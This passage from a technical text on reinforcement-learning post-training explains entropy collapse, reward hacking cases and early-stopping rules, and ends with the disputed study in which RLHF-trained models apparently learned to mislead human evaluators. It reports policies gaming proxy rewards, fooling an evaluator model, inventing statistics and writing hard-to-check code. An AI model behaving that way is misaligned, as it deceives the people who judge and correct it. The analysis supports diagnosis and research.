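Cui and colleagues checked the formula on a 7-billion-parameter model, treating each whole response as one choice. The covariance and the drop in entropy followed similar curves, large early in training and then shrinking. The covariance stayed positive, so entropy kept falling. The covariance was larger on easy problems, where the model's confidence better predicted whether it was right.

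Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, refine this by working out how each sampled token changes entropy. Reinforcing a likely token lowers entropy, and reinforcing a rare one raises it. Penalising a token does the reverse, so a policy also loses entropy when it learns to avoid rare tokens that appeared in wrong answers. In the example, a likely token with an advantage of 1 lowers entropy by 0.04 η, while a rare one with the same advantage raises it by 0.36 η. The likely token is sampled nine times as often, so the two effects cancel. Luo and colleagues prove that they always cancel when advantage does not depend on the token. Entropy therefore collapses because likely tokens are more common in right answers than in wrong ones, and not just because they are sampled more often.

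A small number of tokens matter a great deal. Cui and colleagues scored each token by taking its log-probability and its advantage, subtracting the batch average from each, and multiplying the results. The top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so a likely token is never far above the average, but a rare one can be far below it. Nearly all the extreme scores must therefore come from rare tokens in wrong answers, and much of the early loss of entropy may come from the policy learning what to avoid.

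Their two remedies act on these tokens. Clip-Cov drops the updates for about 2 tokens in 10,000, chosen at random from those with high scores. KL-Cov penalises large changes in the probabilities of the highest-scoring tokens. With KL-Cov, entropy stayed at more than ten times the level where it flattened out under plain GRPO. The table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter model that the DAPO team also used.

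| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8% | 16.2% | 84.2% |
| Clip-Higher | 35.6% | 22.3% | 77.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3% | 22.7% | 87.0% |
| KL-Cov | 36.8% | 30.8% | 84.6% |

Clip-Higher raised the AIME 2024 score by much more here than the two points it added in the DAPO table, but it lowered the score on the easier MATH500 by seven points. It helped early in the run but later became unstable, and performance levelled off and then declined. KL-Cov beat GRPO by an average of 6.4 points across seven benchmarks with this model, but by only 2.0 with a 7-billion-parameter one.

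### Whether entropy sets a ceiling on performance

Cui and colleagues also trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the entropy lost and 76% of the improvement in validation performance. By step 800, a third of the way through training, both figures were above 90%.

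R and the entropy H follow the formula given earlier, R = −a exp(H) + b. R falls roughly linearly as perplexity rises, and its ceiling is b − a, where entropy is zero.

With illustrative values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, the formula gives an accuracy of 27% at 0.5 nats, 38% at 0.1 nats and 39% at 0.05 nats, with a ceiling of 40%. A run at 0.05 nats can therefore gain only about one more percentage point from further training.

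The formula also made good predictions, which suggests that it captures more than two curves flattening out. Fitted to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, it predicted the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The constants hardly changed when the researchers replaced GRPO with two other algorithms, and they varied smoothly with model size.

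The ceiling applies only to runs in which nobody intervenes. KL-Cov got better results than plain GRPO with far more entropy left, which would be impossible if both followed the same curve. Cui and colleagues found no relation between performance and the level at which they held entropy. They say the law may not be universal, because teams with other models or with training data from other policies have seen different patterns. In their experiments, an entropy bonus of 0.005 kept entropy steady but didn't beat the other methods, and a KL penalty kept it steady but made performance worse. The case for the penalty in RLHF rests on runs with reward models, so this result doesn't undermine it. Evidently, preserving entropy is not enough, because it also matters which tokens the policy stays uncertain about.

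### What the covariance formula leaves out

The formula describes a single small update without clipping. It predicts that entropy stays constant when reward is unrelated to how likely a response is. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that this prediction fails in practice and that entropy depends clearly on clipping. It also questions whether entropy directly affects performance, because earlier findings conflict.

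*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that sampling noise can also lower entropy over long runs, even when the average update is zero. In the two-token example, suppose chance moves the likely token's probability from 0.9 to either 0.95 or 0.85, with equal odds. Its average probability is still 0.9, but entropy becomes either 0.20 or 0.42, which averages 0.31, below the original 0.325. A single update can still raise entropy, but the average drifts down over many updates. The proof requires entropy to be a concave function of the parameters along each update, which holds in this example but need not hold everywhere in a real model.

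The theory predicts that entropy should fall on average even if every response earns a reward of −1. Most updates then penalise likely responses and raise entropy slightly, so the average decline must come from rare, large drops. An experiment with that reward produced such drops.

Clip-Higher does little when a run makes one update per batch, and a uniformly higher limit also lets tokens that are already fairly likely gain probability faster. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, therefore raise the limit for rare tokens and lower it for likely ones. They recommend keeping entropy high early in training and letting it fall later, when the policy should be settling on what works. Luo and colleagues instead set a target for entropy. When entropy drops below the target, their method gives more weight to rare tokens in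 right answers, and it returns to ordinary GRPO once entropy recovers. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for more than 5,000 steps without collapsing.

### Loss of diversity in RLHF

The covariance formula also applies to rewards that aren't verifiable. If a reward model tends to give higher scores to the outputs the policy already produces most often, entropy will fall in the same way.

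Entropy fell continuously in a large RLHF run at ByteDance. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the run, which added five million new prompts to an existing million and trained with PPO. The extra prompts brought no improvement. Test scores peaked at about step 3,500 and then gradually declined. On about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model rated the policy's response above a reference answer that was supposed to be hard to beat. The researchers read the responses and found that many were worse than the reference and relied on patterns that inflated the score. This problem was more common and more severe among responses with higher scores.

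Entropy fell before and after the peak in test scores, so no one could have chosen when to stop from the entropy curve alone. Shen and colleagues treat reward hacking and the loss of diversity as two separate limits on RLHF, and they found that neither can be fully fixed. They try instead to have the model learn as much as possible before those limits stop progress. They kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest reward scores and began training with programming and mathematics, where rewards based on programs or known answers are harder to exploit. These changes raised the overall score on one of their test sets by 1.1 points.

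Kirk and colleagues had already measured the loss of diversity in 2023. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, RLHF handled inputs unlike the training data better than supervised fine-tuning did, but its outputs were much less varied on several measures. A team may well accept that trade-off for a model that answers factual questions, but less variety is a real loss in creative writing. Win rates won't show this loss because they compare one response with another.

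Some of this loss is built into the RLHF objective. The policy that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the reference model writes two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer the higher-reward answer only 52.5% of the time. With a KL coefficient β of 0.05, the optimal policy writes that answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the other, or 88% of the time. If the rewards differ by 0.5, the ratio is about 22,000. So even with a perfectly accurate reward model, the optimal policy can strongly favor an answer that people only slightly prefer. Real runs stop short of this optimum, but training moves the policy toward it.

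### Token entropy and variety of content

An entropy curve shows how uncertain the policy is about its next token, not how much its answers differ in substance. For example, a policy that writes 200-token solutions might be certain of every token except one near the start, where it chooses between algebra and geometry with equal odds. Its average entropy is ln 2 / 200, or about 0.003 nats per token, which would usually be read as collapse, even though half its solutions use algebra and half use geometry. A second policy might always use the same method but choose between two synonyms with equal odds at each of the 200 positions. Its average entropy is 0.69 nats per token, even though all its solutions say the same thing.

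*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) finds that entropy is consistently higher at words that steer or connect the reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however". Entropy also tends to be higher where the model checks or corrects its own work. Most other tokens are nearly determined by the preceding text, so averaging over all tokens dilutes the entropy at the few where the policy makes a decision.

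Engineers can measure variety directly by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing them. On mathematics problems, they can count distinct final answers or methods. For open-ended prompts, a judge model can sort the responses by what they claim or recommend. The DAPO team observed that responses to the same prompt were nearly identical, which is stronger evidence of collapse than the run's entropy curve. Sampling settings need to stay fixed across checkpoints because a higher temperature makes any policy look more varied.

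### Healthy declines and explosions

A policy should lose entropy as it learns, and Cui and colleagues' runs made most of their progress while entropy was falling fastest. The loss is a problem when the policy becomes more confident than its accuracy justifies. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that a more severe collapse goes with worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matches its accuracy less well. Accuracy and confidence on held-out problems are therefore worth plotting next to entropy. If confidence keeps rising after accuracy has stopped improving, the policy is narrowing without learning.

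Verma (2026) describes trying to keep entropy steady in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*. The search-agent run in the first section comes from this book. It was the first of five versions, all of which trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia.

| Version | Entropy control | What entropy did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps |
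| 2 | Large entropy bonus | Exploded, and the output became incoherent |
| 3 | Smaller entropy bonus | Never settled at a stable level |
| 4 | Clip-Higher | Collapsed later than in version 1 |
| 5 | Clip-Cov and Clip-Higher | Settled at about 0.73, then drifted down to 0.64 |

Verma argues that a fixed bonus can't work for long because the pressure on entropy changes during training. A bonus that balances it at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 and too strong at step 400. Cui and colleagues found a similarly narrow range, with bonuses of 0.001 and below making little difference and 0.01 causing entropy to explode. Version 4 shows that short tests can mislead, because a change that only delays the problem can still keep a run stable for a few hundred steps.

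Version 5 was the best of the five, but it also used a different reward, so the reasons are less certain than they appear in the table. Its entropy ended more than three times as high as version 1's starting entropy, so these runs give no general figure for healthy entropy. Verma logged the endpoints of the curves and drew in the shape between them. Between steps 500 and 750, while entropy drifted down, accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 5.6 on another. Each set had about 36 questions, so these gains amount to three and two more correct answers, respectively.

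Other runs in the book are also evidence against treating low entropy as a fault. Switching from GRPO to GSPO on a 30-billion-parameter model roughly quadrupled accuracy and lowered entropy. In a search-agent run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high but accuracy only fluctuated.

Entropy can also explode without an entropy bonus. Before the DAPO team weighted all tokens equally, long responses full of gibberish and repetition received too little penalty per token, and entropy and response length rose together. When both rise but accuracy doesn't, the policy is probably generating rambling text, though the entropy curve alone could look like healthy exploration.

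### When a fall counts as collapse

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn the distinction into a rule in *Long-MDR*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter research agent that can make 75 or more rounds of searches and other tool calls in one task. Such an agent is particularly vulnerable to entropy loss because an early choice determines which sources it finds and which leads it can still follow, so even a small loss per token can remove whole lines of inquiry.

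They count a sustained fall in entropy as collapse only if reward has also stopped rising. When both happen, they restore the policy and optimiser state from the last checkpoint before the collapse, then resume with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. They don't use the stronger bonus from the beginning because the policy already explores plenty early in training, and extra randomness would interfere with newly learned behaviour.

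The rule allows a policy to become more confident as long as it is still improving. The evidence for the rescue is weaker. In the main run, the agent scored better on held-out questions after training resumed from step 20. But the test at step 25 allowed 75 rounds of tool calls, as part of a planned increase during training, so the extra rounds may explain some of the improvement.

The rule also assumes that reward is a fair measure of progress, which may not hold in RLHF. In the failed PPO run at Fudan and ByteDance, reward kept rising while the policy settled into a few fixed patterns, so a rule triggered by stalled reward would not have flagged the problem. An RLHF team that adopts the rule should look for a stall in held-out win rate instead, and measure win rate often enough to notice one.

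## DeepSeek-R1: helpfulness reward up, programming scores down

While developing its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek trained a policy using a helpfulness reward model. The reward score rose during training, but the policy got worse at solving problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) charts both trends and describes them as reward hacking.

DeepSeek doesn't report the size of the policy in this run, how far it moved in KL, how response length changed, whether a repeat run gave the same result, or whether the run included any programming problems. The chart shows that helpfulness reward can rise while programming scores fall in a serious training effort, but not how often this happens or why.

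### The reward model and the final training stage

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. Its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. Preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths across the dataset, which should have limited the bias towards long answers.

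The reward model had little opportunity to learn what makes a good programming solution, because none of its training prompts required reasoning. It also scored only the final part of each response, not the reasoning before it. The policy's reasoning could therefore get worse without lowering the helpfulness reward, as long as its answers to everyday questions still read well. This may explain the drop on Codeforces, but DeepSeek didn't test it.

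For the final RL stage of the released model, DeepSeek combined several rewards:

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

A program computed the reasoning reward for mathematics, programming and logic problems. The general reward, for everyday prompts, came from the helpfulness reward model or a separate safety model. The language reward was the share of words in the model's reasoning that were in the intended language.

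This stage lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used everyday prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. If the stage kept the previous one's batch size of 512 responses, those 400 steps covered about 205,000 responses, including those to reasoning problems. If it also kept the previous stage's KL coefficient of only 0.001, the step limit was probably a more important safeguard than the KL penalty.

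| Benchmark | Before the final stage | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard | 75.6% | 92.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Chinese SimpleQA (factual questions) | 66.9% | 63.7% |

The released model improved at both chat and programming. But the table doesn't rule out that the 400 preference steps hurt programming, because the policy had already trained for 1,300 steps on reasoning rewards. Its Codeforces rating could have risen during those steps, fallen during the last 400 and still ended higher than it started.

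Including programming problems may also protect programming skill less than their share of the prompts suggests. If the responses to a problem are all right or all wrong, GRPO gets no training signal about correctness from it. A reward model's scores nearly always differ between responses, so almost every everyday prompt affects the policy. If half the prompts are everyday ones and 60% of the reasoning problems have all-right or all-wrong responses, then out of every 100 prompts, about 50 train the policy to score higher with the reward model and only 20 train it to be correct.

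### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, give much fuller numbers for a smaller run. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward that ignored whether the answer was right. The reward was a simple formula, not a learned reward model:

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

Each feature is measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average, capped at 3. The table shows three early checkpoints from a 476-step run.

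| Step | KL | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33% |

Accuracy fell by a third within the first tenth of the run. KL grew nearly eightfold but stayed so small that a KL limit would probably not have caught the problem. Even if the KL figures are per token, a 150-token response at step 45 would have a total KL of only about 1 nat.

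By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen from 50% to 7%. The responses looked more lawyerly, with about ten times as many citations and legal terms as before.

Most of the lost accuracy came from responses that gave no final answer. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and the share of responses that did so fell from 90% to 11%. The formula rewarded extra length up to about 308 words, which is more than the 256-token limit allowed. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many probably hit the limit before reaching the answer.

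When the trained model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training. The 66% is based on only about 35 answers, and on the smaller test set the model got just one of five right. The run is therefore poor evidence that the model lost any legal ability, and its initial accuracy of 50% on yes-or-no questions suggests that it had little to begin with.

Sahoo and Shenk also logged a "true reward" of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a missing one. This curve barely registered the collapse. From their final evaluation, the average works out as

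before training: 0.900 × (0.556 − 0.444) ≈ 0.10

after training: 0.109 × (0.657 − 0.343) ≈ 0.03

When a model is close to guessing, its right and wrong answers nearly cancel, so the average is about the same whether or not it answers. Engineers should therefore plot the share of missing answers separately.

Sahoo and Shenk's score for detecting lawyerly style also failed. It depended almost entirely on length, so once responses reached the token limit, nearly all scored close to the maximum. A check on citation format was no better. It passed all 12 case names it found in the trained model's held-out responses, including five mentions of "Boxx v. Long", which Sahoo and Shenk suspect is a memorised pattern. A monitor for reward hacking should measure something that the reward doesn't already encourage.

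### A search agent paid for good habits

Verma had a similar problem with the search agent whose entropy logs appear in the previous section. A program computed the agent's reward as the sum of five parts. The main part was F1, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the agent's answer matches the correct one. The agent also earned reward for grounding, or drawing on the passages it had retrieved, and lost reward for making many tool calls, repeating searches and writing malformed tool calls.

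At step 500, reward was rising and the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, the training score had reached about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. At step 1,302, the run collapsed and responses grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416, so truncation was probably not the underlying cause.

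In these figures, reward and accuracy diverge somewhere between steps 500 and 1,000, earlier than the step 1,302 that Verma gives. At step 1,000 the agent was making only about one search per question and its grounding score was about 88%, which doesn't fit Verma's description of an agent that searches a lot to collect reward. A more likely shortcut is to search once and build an answer from whatever comes back, because that earns the grounding reward and avoids most of the penalties even if the answer is wrong.

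Verma's solution was a correctness gate, which scales the reward for good habits by how correct the answer is:

reward = F1 + g(F1) × (grounding − penalties)

g(F1) = F1 × σ(F1)

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The gate g is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. In the illustrative examples below, "habits" stands for grounding minus penalties.

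| Response | F1 | Habits | Simple sum | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but well grounded | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Partly right, not grounded | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Right and well grounded | 1 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.37 |

With the simple sum, the wrong answer scores higher than the partly right one. Reducing the weight on good habits would fix this example, but a wrong answer could still outscore one that was only slightly right. With the gate, a completely wrong answer scores zero.

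A smooth gate gives a partly right answer some credit for good habits, so GRPO has more differences between responses to learn from. Verma prefers it to an on-off switch partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that doesn't matter here, since PPO and GRPO never differentiate the reward.

The gate removes the penalties from wrong answers too, so an agent that repeats the same search many times and then answers wrongly gets no penalty for the repeated searches. The gate also does little if nearly every answer has an F1 of zero, in which case Verma recommends supervised fine-tuning, partial credit or easier problems first.

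Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking. A comparison run rewarded only for F1 collapsed and made excessive tool calls, so the agent needed some reward for good habits. Another run, which used the simple sum without the gate, did worse than the gated run but did not collapse. The simple sum therefore can't be the whole reason for the collapse at step 1,302, though it may well explain the earlier loss of accuracy.

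### Telling the causes apart

Task success can fall even when the reward is sound. In InstructGPT's early PPO runs, labelers preferred the new responses, but the model did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing sensible endings to passages (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* calls this an "alignment tax". A likely reason is that the training included few such tasks.

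OpenAI greatly reduced these losses by mixing in updates on pretraining text, with little effect on labelers' preferences. The model then scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but lower on the other three. Raising the KL coefficient worked less well because it sharply reduced the reward without fully restoring the scores on SQuAD and DROP.

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar trade-off. Scores on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench fell after the last two training stages, which combined the model's thinking and non-thinking modes and then applied RL to general tasks. The Qwen team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and it accepted the loss to make the model more versatile.

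DeepSeek's chart could have the same explanation. A policy trained for hundreds of steps on everyday questions could get worse at programming even if the helpfulness reward is perfectly accurate. The reward and Codeforces curves would look the same whether or not the reward was accurate.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward pays for something else | Have people or an independent judge rate responses to the kind of prompts used in training | Quality falls there too, although reward rises |
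| The policy is losing skills it doesn't practise | Make the same comparison, then add practice on the weaker tasks | Quality rises on training-type prompts, and the lost skills return with practice |
| The evaluation no longer suits the policy | Retest old and new checkpoints with a higher length limit and a more flexible answer parser | Most of the drop disappears |

These causes can occur together, and recovery after extra practice does not prove forgetting. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy earned reward when an evaluator model judged its solutions correct. Late in training, accuracy fell sharply while reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to make the evaluator approve wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. Adding verifiable problems can therefore help with reward hacking as well as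 forgetting, so the table starts with a comparison on the prompts that the reward covers.

When a problem has a known answer, engineers can test the reward more directly by taking several responses to it and checking whether the correct ones get higher rewards than the incorrect ones. Verma's simple sum could fail this test.

How quickly reward rises is another clue to what went wrong. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an RLHF trial in which reward rose only slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The paper attributes this to prompts that the reward model couldn't score reliably. A slow rise in reward fits that explanation better than it fits a policy that has found an easy shortcut.

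Changes to the evaluation are the easiest cause to check, so it makes sense to start there. Missing answers account for nearly all the lost accuracy in the legal run, but Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the policy had learned not to answer or ran out of tokens. Retesting the same model with a higher token limit would distinguish these explanations.

A prompt format that suits the starting model may also lower the trained model's score. DeepSeek found that R1 consistently did worse when the prompt contained worked examples, so a benchmark in that format would understate its ability. When the model always chose its most probable token, scores from a single response per problem also varied a lot between checkpoints. For Codeforces, DeepSeek therefore sampled 16 responses per problem and averaged the results. The number of problems matters too, as one of Verma's rankings changed when the test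 grew from 36 questions to 500.

### Stopping when outside benchmarks fall

Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO while monitoring tests outside the reward, such as GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and MMLU (general knowledge). They stopped the run if scores on any of them began to drop.

The final model's benchmark scores had fallen slightly or not at all, but when Kutalev and Markoff compared its responses with the starting model's, they found it had got worse on some kinds of task. They suspect their reward model judged those tasks poorly. When the better response was the shorter one, the reward model could be very unreliable, and for summaries it agreed with human assessors only 34% of the time. Stopping a run when benchmark scores fall can only guard against declines in the skills those benchmarks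 test.

Kutalev and Markoff also give a reason to stop training once reward levels off. They rescaled the advantages in each batch to a standard size, so updates stayed about the same size after the policy stopped improving. These later updates mostly followed noise and gradually damaged the model. GRPO also rescales advantages, so it may carry the same risk.

A rule that stops a run when any score falls needs to allow for chance. If the skills measured by five benchmarks haven't changed, and each score is independently as likely to rise as to fall, at least one will fall 97% of the time. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead waits for two consecutive declines in an evaluation score, then stops the run and keeps the best checkpoint.

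In their simulation, this rule stopped 99% of runs with reward hacking and only 1.5% of healthy ones. Stopping when the training loss levelled off stopped 38% of the bad runs and 25% of the healthy ones, because the loss flattened in both kinds of run. With much noisier evaluations, the two-decline rule stopped 70% of the bad runs and 14% of the healthy ones.

These figures are probably optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues generated the curves themselves. Evaluation scores in the bad runs rose to a clear peak and then fell, while scores in the healthy runs kept rising apart from random noise. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the rule on real training logs.

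If evaluations come after every 15% of training, waiting for two declines means a run that peaks at 60% continues until 90%. Saving the best checkpoint therefore matters more to the final model than stopping promptly, which mainly saves computing time. The chosen checkpoint needs a fresh test, since the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

*Rufus-Air* tested its final RLHF run on outside prompts every five steps, but it scored the responses with a reward model, so the test may share the training reward's mistakes.

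Early stopping limits the damage but doesn't fix the reward, and training with a better reward can improve the policy further. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), training on a reward model alone steadily raised the reward in counselling and creative writing, but scores on separate benchmarks eventually fell. Adding penalties that changed during training kept quality improving for much longer. On both tasks, the final policy scored higher than the best checkpoint from training on the reward model alone, so even perfectly timed early stopping would have done worse.

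A training run can be worth continuing even if the model's score on an outside benchmark drops. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers used its models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A small loss on a reading comprehension test may be acceptable if the model gets much better at writing. Teams should decide before training which skills the model must keep and how large a drop they will tolerate in the rest, because a decline is easy to excuse once the reward curve looks good.

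## A disputed experiment: human approval up, correctness flat

A team that doubts its reward curve will usually ask people to rate the responses, which works only if people don't make the same mistakes as the reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people do make the same mistakes. In all three experiments, people approved more of the policy's answers after RLHF, but its answers were hardly more likely to be correct. A later check of the code found serious faults in the set-up, and how much of the result holds is still disputed.

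### The tasks, the rewards and the evaluators

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers so they could compare people's judgements with the truth. The first used QuALITY, which has questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The policy chose between two options and wrote an argument for its choice. The second used programming problems from APPS, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with its problem (34 on average).

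They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, using three rewards:

- For questions, a task-specific reward model that imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments.
- Also for questions, a general reward model trained on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two models' replies.
- For programming, a reward of 1 for passing the two easiest tests. This is a program and not a reward model, but Wen and colleagues designed it to imitate people, who in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program.

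The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. The evaluators judged answers the model gave before and after RLHF to 250 questions per dataset. They didn't know which answers came from which version, and they were paid more for correct verdicts.

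| Experiment | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the general-reward experiment, correctness fell by 1.8 points, as Wen and colleagues report. That is enough to work out where the extra approval went. Evaluators make an error when they approve a wrong answer or reject a right one, so as shares of all answers

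approved and wrong = (approval + error − correctness) / 2

approved and right = (approval − error + correctness) / 2

The share of answers that were wrong but approved rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points, while the share that were correct and approved rose by (9.4 − 7.4 − 1.8) / 2 = 0.1, so nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong answers.

The rise in how often evaluators accepted wrong answers is better evidence than the rise in approval. With 250 answers per model, the difference between two approval rates has a standard error of up to about 4.5 points, so a 6.0-point rise could easily be chance. The figures for wrong answers come from only about 100 questions that both models got wrong, but the changes of 18 to 24 points are roughly three standard errors.

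The wrong answers had become harder to catch, though the evaluators were no less careful. They used the full three minutes on questions with both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the original model's. In one case the policy invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. One wrong program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote for it, but only 26.8% of the full set. The trained policy's incorrect programs also had more tangled control flow and fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests.

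### Why the usual curves would miss this

In most of the failures covered so far, reward rose while some independent measure of quality fell or stalled. In this experiment, the independent measure is human approval, which rises along with reward. A team without known answers to check against would see both rise and conclude that the run had worked. Reading samples might not help, because readers can be misled in the same way.

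Making the reward match people's judgments more closely doesn't solve the problem either. In the programming experiment, the two-test reward agreed with evaluators' verdicts more than true correctness did. Its correlation with those verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.49 for correctness, and was almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another.

Evaluators can also be wrong because they judge too early. *RLHS* (2025) had people use models in a marketplace setting and rate them before and after learning the outcome. Satisfaction with the RLHF model dropped sharply afterwards, and people's first ratings had no significant correlation with how much the model had helped them. A model trained on feedback that took simulated outcomes into account got slightly lower first ratings, but they correlated significantly with how much it had helped.

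An independent evaluation needs new evaluators who also have information, time or expertise that did not go into the reward. For example, Wen and colleagues' gold labels for QuALITY came from several people with no time limit.

### What the re-examination found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) reran this work's code, originally planning to build on it. With the general reward model on QuALITY, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the published results. But their trained policies each gave one letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The published starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

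The code may explain this result. It cut each passage to 482 tokens before giving it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the question, and it judged that 86% to 89% did not. GPT-4o was a reasonable judge of this, since it chose the right answer 92% to 95% of the time when given the full passages. The reward models scored arguments about the passage without receiving any of it.

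For the programming task, the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suspect that the token limit encouraged dense programs, which would be harder for evaluators to read.

They then corrected one experiment, QuALITY with the general reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer inputs, gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. Reward and accuracy now rose together, and accuracy went from 49% to 72%. (Elsewhere they give the starting figure as 36%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the lower figure probably includes unfinished answers.)

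The corrected run also gave the reward model new instructions, which called for low scores for wrong answers and marked which of the policy's quotations really appeared in the passage. Invented evidence was one of the main ways the original policy misled people, so the corrected run added a safeguard as well as fixing a bug.

A second run kept the new model and instructions but brought back the shortened passages and the reward model that wasn't shown the passage. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the missing text matters a lot for learning the task. But Chandna and colleagues saw no reward hacking in this run, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the original hacking was "entirely due to" the missing text. Changing the model or the instructions must have been enough to remove it, but they didn't test the two changes separately.

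They counted a run as reward hacking only if reward rose and accuracy fell. That definition excludes runs in which reward rises while accuracy stays flat, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported. Only a new human study could show whether people would have found the second run's wrong answers more convincing.

### Which claims survive

| Claim in the original paper | Effect of the re-examination |
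|---|---|
| The effect arises from standard RLHF practice | Badly weakened for questions, because neither the policy nor the reward model had the text it needed |
| Questions, general reward: reward rises without correctness | Reproduced with the original code, reversed in the corrected run |
| Questions, task-specific reward | Not rerun, but the reward model has the same missing passage |
| Programming | Not rerun; a milder form of truncation affects it |
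| Evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained policies | Not retested, and still stands for the policies as trained |

The programming result holds up best. Its reward came from running the program, so it didn't depend on a reward model with missing inputs. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimising for human feedback can encourage a model to mislead people, and say this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' reactions.

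Wen's team replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. A reward model that wasn't given the article was meant to imitate people with too little time to check every answer against a long text. The team added that truncation is common in RL software, and that it had not prompted, fine-tuned or explicitly rewarded the models to deceive.

This defence is reasonable for a reward model with limited information, but less so for one given none of the passage, since the paper's own evaluators could read it for three minutes. It also doesn't justify giving the policy so little of the text, because a developer who wants correct answers has no reason to withhold it. Chandna and colleagues also complain that the paper never mentions these choices. An appendix table omits the passage from the reward models' inputs, but it omits it from the policy's inputs too, so readers couldn't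 have learned from it what each model was given.

Without a new human study on a corrected pipeline, the experiment is good evidence that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing to people when the reward is badly informed, but poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does this.

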